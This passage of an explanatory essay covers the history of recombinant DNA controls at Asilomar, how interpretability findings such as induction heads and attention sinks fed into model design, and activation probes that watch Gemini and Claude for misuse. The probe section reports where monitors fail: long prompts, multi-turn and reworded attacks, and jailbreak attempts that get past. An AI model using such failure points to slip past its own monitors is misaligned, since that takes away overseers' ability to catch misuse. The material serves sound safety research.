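
4⁶ = 4,096 letters

of random DNA. The monkey virus SV40 has about 5,200 letters and a single EcoRI site. The enzyme cuts the two strands at staggered points, which leaves four unpaired letters, AATT, on each end. Those letters pair with the AATT on any other piece that EcoRI has cut, whatever species it came from, and a second enzyme seals the join. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, discovered these "sticky ends".

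Berg's group joined SV40 to bacterial genes that same year by a slower method, adding matching ends to the pieces. In 1973 Boyer and Stanley Cohen used EcoRI to combine two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome. Each plasmid carried resistance to a different antibiotic, and *E. coli* took up the combined ring and copied it. Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA," when Boyer described the enzyme at a conference that June.

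Bacteria and human cells use the same genetic code, so a bacterium with a human gene can make the human protein. In 1978 researchers at Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, and at the City of Hope hospital in California made human insulin in *E. coli*. The FDA approved it in October 1982. People with diabetes had injected insulin from pigs and cattle since the 1920s, so the new product mainly replaced a drug that already worked, but making it did not depend on slaughterhouses.

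### The pause of 1974

The worry started in 1971, when Berg was planning to combine SV40 with bacterial genes and Mertz was interested in whether bacteria would copy the result. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object that SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and that *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Berg put off the bacterial part and never carried it out. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, argues that the experiments planned by Berg's students set off the fear and excitement about the new technique.

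After Boyer's talk in 1973, scientists at the conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The academy turned to Berg, whose committee published a letter in July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they didn't already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. Many scientists objected, but Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that all of them observed the pause.

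In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They had little data, and they had stopped the experiments that could have supplied more. On the third evening a panel of lawyers described how courts and regulators might hold scientists liable for accidents. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to agree on something themselves. The next day they voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards. Four or five people opposed the final statement, among them Cohen and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter.

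In *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) adopted the principle that containment should match the estimated risk of each experiment. They wanted strict protection at first, with changes as knowledge improved. They ruled out a few experiments for the time being, including any with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, turned the principle into guidelines in June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes two scales, P1 to P4 for the laboratory, which ranged from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers, and EK1 to EK3 for the bacterium. EK1 allowed the standard laboratory strain, K-12, which is unlikely to settle in the human bowel. EK2 required a strain so weakened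 that only about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required researchers to confirm the weakness by feeding the bacteria to animals.

Ten millilitres of a dense culture can hold 10 billion bacteria. If somebody spilled that much of an EK2 strain, about 100 cells would survive, so laboratories still needed physical barriers.

### A bacterium designed to die

Roy Curtiss, a geneticist at the University of Alabama, built the best-known disabled strain, chi-1776. His patent, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, records how often his first ideas failed.

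Curtiss mainly wanted a strain that could not build its cell wall outside the laboratory. *E. coli* needs a substance called DAP to build the wall, and a cell bursts if it grows without it. Curtiss used a mutation in a gene for making DAP, so the strain should have survived only where people supplied DAP. But the bacteria grew in broth without added DAP and survived passing through rats. The mutation could reverse, and it apparently still let the cell make a little DAP. So he deleted a second gene in the same pathway, since a cell cannot easily regain a gene it has lost. The bacteria could still survive without DAP under some conditions, because they made colanic acid, a slimy material that coats the cell.

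Another deletion stopped the bacteria from making colanic acid and also made them very sensitive to ultraviolet light. They now died without DAP, but they still survived passage through the rats. Curtiss then removed their ability to make thymidine, a building block of DNA. The resulting strain, chi-1776, also had a changed outer membrane that made it more sensitive to bile in the intestine. *D-Alanine-Controlled Transient Intestinal Mono-Colonization with Non-Laboratory-Adapted Commensal E. coli Strain HS* reports that chi-1776 did not survive passage through germ-free rats.

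All of this depended on knowing which genes performed which function, and on finding out what compensated when one of them failed. Curtiss also wanted deletions, or two mutations affecting the same function, wherever possible. Suppose that one cell in a million reverses a given mutation. Among 10 billion cells, 10,000 would regain the function. If two independent mutations must both reverse, the expected number is

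10¹⁰ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 0.01

or one chance in a hundred that any cell does. A less weakened strain, DP50, shows the danger. When researchers gave germ-free animals more than 10 million cells of it, bacteria that had regained the ability to make DAP settled in the gut permanently.

The changes also improved capability. Curtiss first disabled the strain's restriction system, the defence Arber had explained, so that the bacteria would accept foreign DNA. The weak cell wall also made it easier to break the cells open and recover the DNA. But *Safety by design* reports that researchers eventually gave up chi-1776 for strains that were easier to work with. Many current laboratory strains have milder versions of the same weaknesses.

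### Relaxing the rules

Between 1976 and 1979, members of the US Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate recombinant DNA research, but none became law. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that Donald Fredrickson, then director of NIH, preferred guidelines because he could revise them quickly. NIH could enforce them by withholding grants, and federal agencies made the few private laboratories comply.

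Scientists who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the *E. coli* strain K-12 was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. Looser rules took effect in January 1979. UC San Diego's *Escherichia coli Strains and NIH Guidelines* now lists most work with K-12 as exempt. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health.

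If ordinary K-12 was harmless, as that record suggests, then chi-1776, a weakened version of it, prevented little harm. Fredrickson objects to judging Asilomar by what people learned afterwards, and the precautions were reasonable for people who could not yet estimate the risk. The rules more certainly helped by allowing research to continue while scientists learned which precautions they could drop.

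### What Asilomar left out

The conference's organisers chose the participants. On the third day, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group that included working geneticists, asking for the pause to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff later objected that NIH should not regulate research it funded. NIH's advisory committee added lay members from 1978, a change that Fredrickson accepted reluctantly but later supported.

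The agenda also left out weapons and commerce. In Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, a campaign group's newsletter, the historian Susan Wright argues that the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses because the meeting's purpose was to support voluntary controls that NIH had already decided on. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that one organiser knew of a pending patent application on gene splicing but didn't mention it because the news might have wrecked the meeting.

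Berg replied that such uses were far in the future, while the experiments were about to begin. He also thought the public trusted the scientists because they had raised the alarm themselves, against their own interests and in front of reporters. His first argument is persuasive for gene therapy but weak for weapons and commerce. The Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, was already building a secret programme to engineer germs for war, and engineered insulin was on sale within eight years. The patent weakens his second argument too. Berg believed a meeting like Asilomar would fail today partly because economic self-interest now gets in the way, but scientists already had such interests in 1975.

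Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* describes a 2025 anniversary meeting that had more than 300 participants and whose programme included biological weapons.

### CRISPR

Biologists found a second cutting tool in another bacterial defence. Many bacteria keep short pieces of DNA from past viruses in a part of the chromosome called CRISPR. They copy these pieces into RNA, a close relative of DNA, and the RNA guides a cutting protein to any matching virus. In 2007 researchers at Danisco, a Danish food company, showed that adding a piece of viral DNA to a dairy bacterium made it resistant to that virus. The company used the discovery to protect the cultures that make yogurt and cheese.

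In 2012 a team led by Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier showed that they could make the protein Cas9 cut a DNA sequence of their choice by giving it a matching guide. EcoRI recognises only one sequence, which would occur nearly 800,000 times in 3.2 billion letters of random DNA, about the length of the human genome. A Cas9 guide matches 20 letters. There are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, possible sequences of that length, so a well-chosen guide can have a single exact match in the genome. Cas9 sometimes cuts near-matches too, and researchers have to check for these.

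Britain approved the first CRISPR treatment, Casgevy, in November 2023. Doctors remove a patient's blood-forming cells, edit them so that they produce a form of haemoglobin that normally declines after birth, and return them. Of 29 patients with sickle-cell disease whom researchers had followed long enough to assess, 28 had no severe pain crisis for at least a year.

Control was less successful. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with edited embryos before the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed to it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. His edits did not reproduce the natural mutation known to protect people from the virus. Chinese guidelines had barred such work since 2003 but carried no criminal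 penalty. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

The 1974 pause was easier to enforce because few laboratories could splice genes, and most of those depended on one funder. By 2018, CRISPR was cheap and widespread, so one determined scientist could ignore a consensus.

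### Mirror bacteria

Biologists have also called for restraint over mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet build. Life uses left-handed building blocks in its proteins and right-handed ones in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse both, so immune systems and microbes that recognise their targets by shape might fail to stop it. In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries published a warning, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Some had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, and they believe that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* cites estimates that it is more than ten years away. Experts at a workshop in September 2025 disagreed about whether such bacteria could survive in nature. One suggested stopping short of a mirror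 ribosome, the machinery that would make mirror proteins. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes a code of conduct and voluntary commitments first, then regulation. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* rejects secrecy because the materials and skills are already spread around the world, much as knowledge of fission was when Szilard tried to contain it. Restraint has required little sacrifice so far, since chemists can make mirror molecules for drugs without a living mirror cell.

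### Answers to the four questions

1. **Did the explanation come before the working thing?** Yes. Arber explained restriction about ten years before anyone spliced genes, and Danisco's experiment came five years before the Cas9 tool. Breeding is much older than both, but it could not move a gene between distant species.
2. **What did people first use the explanation for?** They used restriction enzymes to map and splice DNA, and CRISPR to protect dairy cultures, which is capability. The disabled bacteria followed gene splicing within about three years.
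3. **Would the gain have come without it?** Probably not for decades. Someone might have stumbled on a cutting enzyme, but would have had little reason to see it as a tool. Laboratories could have adopted airlocks and gloves from ordinary microbiology, whereas chi-1776 required detailed knowledge of bacterial genes.
4. **What besides knowledge did control require?** It took scientists willing to stop, a funder that could withhold money, and a committee that kept revising the rules. Once the tools were cheap, control of embryo editing also needed criminal law.

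## Discoveries inside models that changed model design

Critics of interpretability fear that safety research will unintentionally make AI more capable, much as research on how bacteria resist viruses led to a tool for editing genes. The best place to look for this spillover is model design (the arrangement of a network's layers and the arithmetic inside each), because designers usually publish both the change and the gain.

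When researchers cite an interpretability finding in support of a model design, the finding may have contributed a lot or very little. A finding causes a design when researchers locate a fault inside a model and change the part responsible. It inspires a design when it suggests what to try, although other hints might have led to the same idea. Researchers may also cite a finding afterwards to explain why a design they already had works.

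### Repairing an image network

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues won an image-recognition contest with a neural network that made far fewer errors than its rivals, but nobody could fully explain why it worked. Zeiler and Fergus (*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, 2013) rebuilt the network and looked inside. The network slides small filters across a picture. Each filter is a grid of weights that responds to a pattern, such as an edge. Zeiler and Fergus picked one activation, set the others in its layer to zero, and ran the network's steps backwards to the pixels. This showed which part of the picture had caused the activation.

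Zeiler and Fergus saw two faults in the original network. The first layer's filters responded to very fine or very coarse patterns, with little in between. The second layer contained aliasing, false patterns that appear when an image is sampled too sparsely, because the first layer's filters moved four pixels at a time. They shrank these filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7 and moved them two pixels at a time. The share of test pictures whose correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

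The finding led to the new design, but some of the improvement may come from extra computation. The new first layer does about 60% more arithmetic because it applies each filter at four times as many positions, though each filter has 49 weights instead of 121. Enlarging three later layers then cut the error to 16.0%, but that change was not based on any picture of the filters.

Zeiler and Fergus also covered parts of each picture with a grey square to test whether the network recognised the object or only its surroundings. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability the network assigned to "Pomeranian" dropped sharply.

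### Induction heads

Most language models are Transformers, which relate words to each other through attention. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, an attention head computes a query (what it is looking for), a key (what the token can match) and a value (what the head will copy). At token i, the head gives each token j up to that point the weight

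weight on j = e^(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ e^(qᵢ·kₘ)

and adds up the values in those proportions.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that carry out a simple rule: if A was followed by B earlier in the text, then after the next A, predict B. The team, at Anthropic, had first found them in tiny models. One of its examples is the opening of *Harry Potter*, in which the name "Dursleys" ends with the tokens "urs" and "leys". When "urs" appears again, two layers cooperate to predict "leys":

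1. A head in the first layer copies information about each token into the token after it. The first "leys" now carries the information that "urs" came before it.
2. At the new "urs", a head in the next layer looks for a token that "urs" came before, and finds "leys".
3. That head copies "leys" and raises its probability as the next token.

One ordinary layer can't do this, because the key for "leys" would depend only on "leys". The rule also causes mistakes. After models learned it in training, they became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had always been followed by "Dursley" until then.

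Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads produce most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They compared the prediction error at the 500th token with the error at the 50th. Early in training, the difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 on a logarithmic scale, so the model gave the correct 500th token about 1.5 times (e^0.4) the probability it gave the correct 50th token. Induction heads formed in the same period. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the heads removed almost all in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

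They also tested the account by changing the design. If a head only needs to know the previous token, then mixing each key with the key before it should let a single layer do the job:

new kⱼ = s × kⱼ + (1 − s) × kⱼ₋₁

Training chooses s, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. With these "smeared" keys, one-layer models developed in-context learning for the first time, and deeper models developed it earlier. The change was meant to test an explanation, but readers could also take it as a way to improve models.

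### What state space models lacked

Attention is expensive on long texts. It compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the comparisons, and the model has to store every key and value. A state space model instead keeps a summary of fixed size, the state h, and updates it at each token x:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

It then computes its output from h. By 2022 such models did well on audio but trailed Transformers on language.

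Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the account of induction heads to find out why. They gave two-layer models two toy tasks. In the induction task, the model must recall what followed a special token. In the associative recall task, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and must answer "2" when given "a".

| Model | Induction (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) |
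|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

S4D and Gated State Spaces were existing state space models. From their failures the team concluded that such models could not reliably remember what came after a particular token, or compare tokens at different places in the text. Its new layer, H3, added a part for each. A shift keeps the last few tokens in order, so the layer knows what came just before. Multiplication then compares tokens, because a product is large only when both factors are. In simplified form,

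output = Q × memory(shift(K) × V)

where Q, K and V play the roles of query, key and value. The table follows the part of a layer that handles the key "a" through a short example.

| Token | Was the previous token "a"? | Stored value | Is this token "a"? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | no | none | yes | none |
| 2 | yes | 2 | no | none |
| c | no | 2 | no | none |
| 4 | no | 2 | no | none |
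| a | no | 2 | yes | 2 |

The design also helped on real text, as measured by perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. At 125 million parameters (weights), Gated State Spaces scored 24.0, H3 21.0 and a Transformer 20.6, so H3 closed almost nine-tenths of the gap between Gated State Spaces and the Transformer.

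For larger models, the team used a hybrid that kept two ordinary attention layers. At 2.7 billion parameters, its perplexity on a large text collection was 5.4, against 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a Transformer of the same size trained on the same collection. It averaged 56.8% on a set of language-understanding tests when given no examples, against 55.5% for the better of two Transformers. A 1.3-billion-parameter version generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer.

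These results are weaker evidence about induction heads than they seem. At 125 million parameters, the H3 hybrid scored 19.6. Gated State Spaces, which had failed both toy tasks, scored 19.8 with two added attention layers. Once attention supplied the missing recall, H3's special parts improved the score by only 0.2. The induction task came from Anthropic's work, but Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper for associative recall.

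### From H3 to today's hybrids

H3's shift survived as the short convolution, which blends each token's activations with those of the few tokens before it. With a width of four, it computes

yₜ = w₀xₜ + w₁xₜ₋₁ + w₂xₜ₋₂ + w₃xₜ₋₃

and training chooses the weights w. Hyena, a successor to H3 published in February 2023, also used a short convolution. Its designers thanked "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers", in words that *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* reproduces. In December 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, which combined a short convolution with a more important change. How much Mamba stores or forgets depends on the token it is reading, so it can keep a name and skip a filler word.

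The blog post *Mamba-3 Part 1*, by Mamba-3's designers, says that Anthropic's smeared keys inspired H3's shift, that the RWKV-4 model used a similar device, and that Mamba then popularized the short convolution in its present form. It calls the short convolution a core part of most of the best models of this kind. This account is close to first-hand, though written years later, because Dao worked on H3, Mamba and Mamba-3.

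Large companies now use these layers. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2026) lists Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 2, IBM's Granite 4.0, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear among the hybrids that mix attention with layers that need less computation. For those layers, Nemotron Nano 2 and Granite 4.0 use Mamba-2, Qwen3-Next uses a related design called Gated DeltaNet, and Kimi Linear uses a refinement of Gated DeltaNet. All three designs include a short convolution. Qwen3-Next has 80 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the largest H3 model. Alibaba used Gated DeltaNet again in Qwen3.5 in February 2026.

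For a 1-billion-parameter model reading about 8,000 tokens, Bae and colleagues calculate that a Transformer must store 256 mebibytes of keys and values, while a pure Mamba model must store only 13.4 mebibytes of state. In their experiments on models with up to 3 billion parameters, hybrids also beat models with a single kind of layer by up to 2.9% in accuracy. But the memory saving comes from the fixed-size state, which researchers took from signal processing, and the short convolution only makes that state more useful for language.

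### How Mamba-3 replaced the short convolution

Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, removed the separate convolution. Their new update is

hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + βₜBₜ₋₁xₜ₋₁ + γₜBₜxₜ

The state now takes in the previous token as well as the current one, which amounts to a convolution of width two inside the update. The paper derives this change from a more accurate way to approximate a continuous process in steps. It also adds constants, or biases, to B and to the matching output weights, and compares four versions at 440 million parameters.

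| Version | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Old update, no biases | 16.68 |
| New update, no biases | 16.49 |
| New update and biases | 15.72 |
| New update, biases and a short convolution | 15.85 |

Putting the short convolution back made the model slightly worse. The new update alone gained only 0.19, and adding the biases gained another 0.77. The comparison did not include a version with the biases and the old update, so it can't show whether the biases need the new update to work. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that the update and the biases both act somewhat like a convolution, but they did not establish the mechanism.

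A simpler explanation of the short convolution may be that those who built on induction heads partly optimised for a toy recall task. In a note on Ecosyste.ms, a code directory, RWKV's developers say that a convolution of width four greatly helps models learn such a task, but not real language. Mamba-3's designers also found toy recall harder to train without the convolution, but removing it did not hurt retrieval on more realistic tests.

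### Would designers have found it anyway?

RWKV's version of the device, the token shift, mixes each token's activations with those of the token before:

new xₜ = xₜ + μ(xₜ₋₁ − xₜ)

Setting μ = 1 − s turns this into the formula for smeared keys. The main difference is that RWKV mixes the activations before it computes keys and values. It also learns a separate μ for each activation.

According to RWKV's own history, its creator, who uses the name BlinkDL, found the token shift in 2020, before anyone had described induction heads. A project's later claim to have been first is weak evidence, but other work makes this one believable. *Primer* (2021) reports an automated search in which Google researchers had a program try many changes to the Transformer and keep those that trained efficiently. The search used no theory of how models recall text, and one of the most useful changes it found was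 a convolution of width three on queries, keys and values. The paper appeared that September, about three months before Anthropic's first paper on induction heads.

*Eagle and Finch* (2024), in which RWKV's developers describe two newer versions of the model, explains that the token shift allows induction heads to form within a single layer. This is a justification after the fact, since earlier versions already had the token shift.

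So the short convolution would almost certainly have reached state space models without interpretability. The delay would probably have been short, since RWKV-4 had a similar device at about the same time as H3. Fu and colleagues did learn where to look from interpretability, which may have saved them months of trying other changes.

Other designers relied on the explanation more heavily. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) starts from research on induction heads and changes attention so that keys and values can draw on neighbouring tokens. With this change, models need less width and fewer layers to learn induction, and they did better than ordinary Transformers in many of the experiments. In January 2025 the Chinese company Baichuan released Baichuan-M1, a 14-billion-parameter medical model that applies short convolutions to keys and values, and gave the same reason.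 The KV shifting paper also suggests that the change may make induction heads easier to locate, which would help interpretability.

### Did any of it survive scaling?

In 2023 Lawrence Chan couldn't name any advance credited to interpretability that had continued to work as models grew. He was probably right at the time. The largest H3 model had 2.7 billion parameters, and the hybrid version owed most of its success to attention. By March 2024, Chan had read the Mamba paper and thought his argument was much weaker. He still gave interpretability little credit, because researchers had studied models on toy tasks long before anyone knew about induction heads.

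Commercial hybrids from 2025 and 2026, with tens of billions of parameters, use a device that H3's designers took from interpretability, which settles the narrower point. Chan's doubt about whether interpretability deserves the credit has held up better, given RWKV and *Primer*. The main advantage of these hybrids is that they cost less to run on long texts. This counts as capability, but it does not show that interpretability helped anyone build the most capable model of its day. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the designs of their strongest models, so outsiders can't check whether those models use anything similar.

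### Attention sinks

The weights in an attention head always add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant, so many heads put most of their weight on the first token or two, whatever those tokens are. Guangxuan Xiao of MIT and his colleagues described these "attention sinks" in 2023, after examining the attention weights in Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta.

Researchers wanted chatbots to run indefinitely without storing every key and value. When they kept only the most recent tokens, models broke down as soon as the first token left memory. Suppose an attention head gives the first token a score of 5 and each of ten others a score of 0. Since e⁵ is about 148, the first token gets 148/158, or 94%, of the weight, and each of the others gets 0.6%. If the program deletes the first token, each of the others gets 10%, 16 times as much as before, so a head that had been adding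 almost nothing now adds a lot of irrelevant material.

Xiao's team therefore kept the first four tokens permanently, along with the most recent ones. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, perplexity was 5,158 when only the last 1,024 tokens were kept, and 5.40 when the first four and the last 1,020 were kept. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, which shows that their position mattered far more than their meaning. Models then ran stably over 4 million tokens, up to 22 times as fast as with the best earlier method, which recomputed the recent window for every new token. However, they could not recall anything that had left the window.

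The explanation caused this method, and no retraining was necessary. It also suggested a change to the design, because a model that needs somewhere to put unused attention could have a place built in. In gpt-oss, the open models that OpenAI released in August 2025, each head learns a number b and computes

weight on j = e^(score of j) / (e^b + Σₘ e^(score of m))

With b = 5, the ten tokens in the example keep 0.6% each and the remaining 94% goes to no token. OpenAI has not published how much this improves the models. *x transformers*, an open-source library of Transformer variants, describes another remedy, which adds "register" tokens to reduce abnormally large activations. It links these activations to the same inability to attend to nothing.

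Alibaba's Qwen team measured the effects of a related change in 2025. It multiplied each attention head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token, so that the model can suppress a head's output when it isn't useful. The team compared about 30 variants, including some in models with 15 billion parameters. The best gates lowered perplexity by up to 0.2 and raised scores on a broad knowledge test by about 2 points. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 47% to 5%. Qwen3-Next uses this gated attention alongside its Gated DeltaNet layers.

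The gain can't all be credited to research on sinks, because gates are an old device in neural networks and the Qwen team found the best place for one by testing many positions. The team's analysis of sinks came largely afterwards and helps explain why gated models handle long texts better.

### How much credit each finding deserves

| Finding | Change in design | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps and aliasing in image filters | Smaller filters and steps | Cause |
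| Induction heads | Shift and multiplication in H3 | Inspiration, with a specific diagnosis |
| Induction heads | Convolutions on keys and values in Baichuan-M1 | Cause, by its designers' account |
| Induction heads | RWKV's token shift | Later justification |
| Attention sinks | Keeping the first tokens in memory | Cause |
| Attention sinks | Gated attention | Mostly later justification |

Only some of these cases are strictly spillovers, meaning capability gains from safety work. Olsson and colleagues hoped that understanding Transformers would help with safety problems, whereas Zeiler and Fergus wanted better image recognition and Xiao's team wanted cheaper chatbots. The discoveries that most clearly changed model design came mostly from people who were trying to improve models from the start. These cases are therefore stronger evidence that understanding helps capability than that safety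 research does.

Gains for control are harder to find, partly because few of these researchers looked for them. The studies of new language-model designs report perplexity, accuracy and speed, but not whether people could predict or correct the new models more reliably, so we can't tell whether the changes also helped control, harmed it or made no difference.

### Answers to the four questions

1. **Did the explanation come before the working thing?** Transformers and image networks worked before anyone explained them. The account of induction heads came nine months before H3, but after *Primer* and, by its creator's account, after RWKV's token shift. The account of attention sinks came before the streaming method built on it.
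2. **What did people first use the explanation for?** They used it to make models more accurate or cheaper to run, which is capability. Zeiler and Fergus also checked what their network was looking at, but no safeguard in wide use came from induction heads or attention sinks.
3. **Would the gain have come without it?** The short convolution would have, and gated attention probably would too. Keeping the first few tokens is simple enough for somebody to have hit on by chance, but the explanation told Xiao's team exactly what to keep.
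4. **What besides knowledge did control require?** It required a safety property to measure and someone with a reason to measure it, and these projects mostly had neither. A designer who wanted more capability already had standard tests and could try an idea on a small model without anyone's permission.

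## Probes that watch deployed models for misuse

Companies that serve language models to the public want enough control to catch people seeking help with a cyberattack or a weapon without refusing everyone else. Training a model to refuse such requests doesn't always work, so companies also monitor conversations. The monitor can be a second language model, but one as capable as the first could double the computing bill. A probe costs far less because it reuses activations the first model has already computed.

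### From activations to an alarm

A linear probe takes the weighted sum of the activations h, with weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the result into a score p between 0 and 1:

z = w·h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The program raises an alarm when p exceeds a chosen threshold.

To train the probe, engineers label each request y = 1 if it is harmful and y = 0 if it is harmless, and adjust only w and b. After each example, training adds η(y − p)h to w and η(y − p) to b, where η is a small step size. Both w and b start at zero, so p starts at 0.5 for every request. If the first example is a harmful request with h = (2, 0.5), then y − p is 0.5, and a step size of η = 0.1 changes w to (0.1, 0.025) and b to 0.05. For a harmless request, y − p is negative, so training subtracts a multiple of h from w and lowers b.

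Suppose training ends with w = (2, −2) and b = −1.

| Request | h | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into a company's server | (2, 0.5) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Explain how a famous break-in worked | (1.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Break into a server, in vaguer words | (1.4, 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Fix a bug in a web page | (0.5, 2) | −4 | 0.02 |

No threshold sorts all four correctly, because the history question scores higher than the vaguer attack. A threshold of 0.5 catches both attacks but also flags the history question, and raising it to 0.8 stops flagging the question but misses the vaguer attack. Real probes have the same problem, with thousands of activations for every token.

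### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests closely resemble those made in ordinary security work. The training data included attacks that security experts selected and labelled, harmless questions that look similar (such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked), synthetic conversations that turn malicious over several turns, and ordinary traffic without personal details.

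The simplest probe averaged its score over all the tokens in a prompt. The probe the team selected passed the activations through a small neural network, took weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and kept the highest average. The team compared both with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a monitor.

| | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
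| Ordinary coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Reworded by another model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The team also calculated an overall error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. It was 2.6% for the selected probe, 2.0% for Flash and 3.7% for the cheaper Flash Lite. The probe came close to Flash's performance at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

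The simple probe failed on long prompts because it averaged the scores of all the tokens. Suppose 100 harmful tokens each score +5 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, and all the others score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Using the score of the highest window instead preserves the +5, but a long prompt has more windows that could raise a false alarm. If each of 90,000 separate windows has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 9%. A linear probe that used the highest running average of its scores missed only 1.7% of attacks in long prompts but flagged 13.6% of the harmless ones. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

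Attacks unlike the training examples remained a weakness, and determined users can still find wordings that evade every monitor in the comparison. But Google used these findings when it added misuse probes to the versions of Gemini the public uses.

### Anthropic's two-stage system

Anthropic's first monitors were separate language models that checked users' questions and Claude's answers to detect when people were using Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that these monitors increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic later tested a classifier that reused the model's activations and added one layer's worth of computation. It slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25% more computation.

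Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, went further and trained a linear probe on activations from every layer of Claude. The training examples were synthetic exchanges, generated from written rules about what is allowed, with one label for each whole exchange. But a harmful answer may begin innocently, and a simple training method would penalise the probe for giving the innocent opening a low score. The team therefore averaged z over 16 tokens at a time and gave each position t the weight

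weight on t = e^(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ e^(z̄ₛ)

where z̄ is the averaged score. Training then concentrates on the positions that look most suspicious, and an innocent opening hardly counts.

The team tested the probe and other monitors on about 7,000 recorded attempts to extract weapons information, with each monitor set to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attempts got past the probe. The probe did better than a very small language model and almost as well as a monitor built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. It also tended to make different mistakes from the separate models, so combining it with one of them worked better than using either alone.

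In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku monitor. The combined score is

0.55 × z from the probe + 0.45 × z from the Haiku monitor

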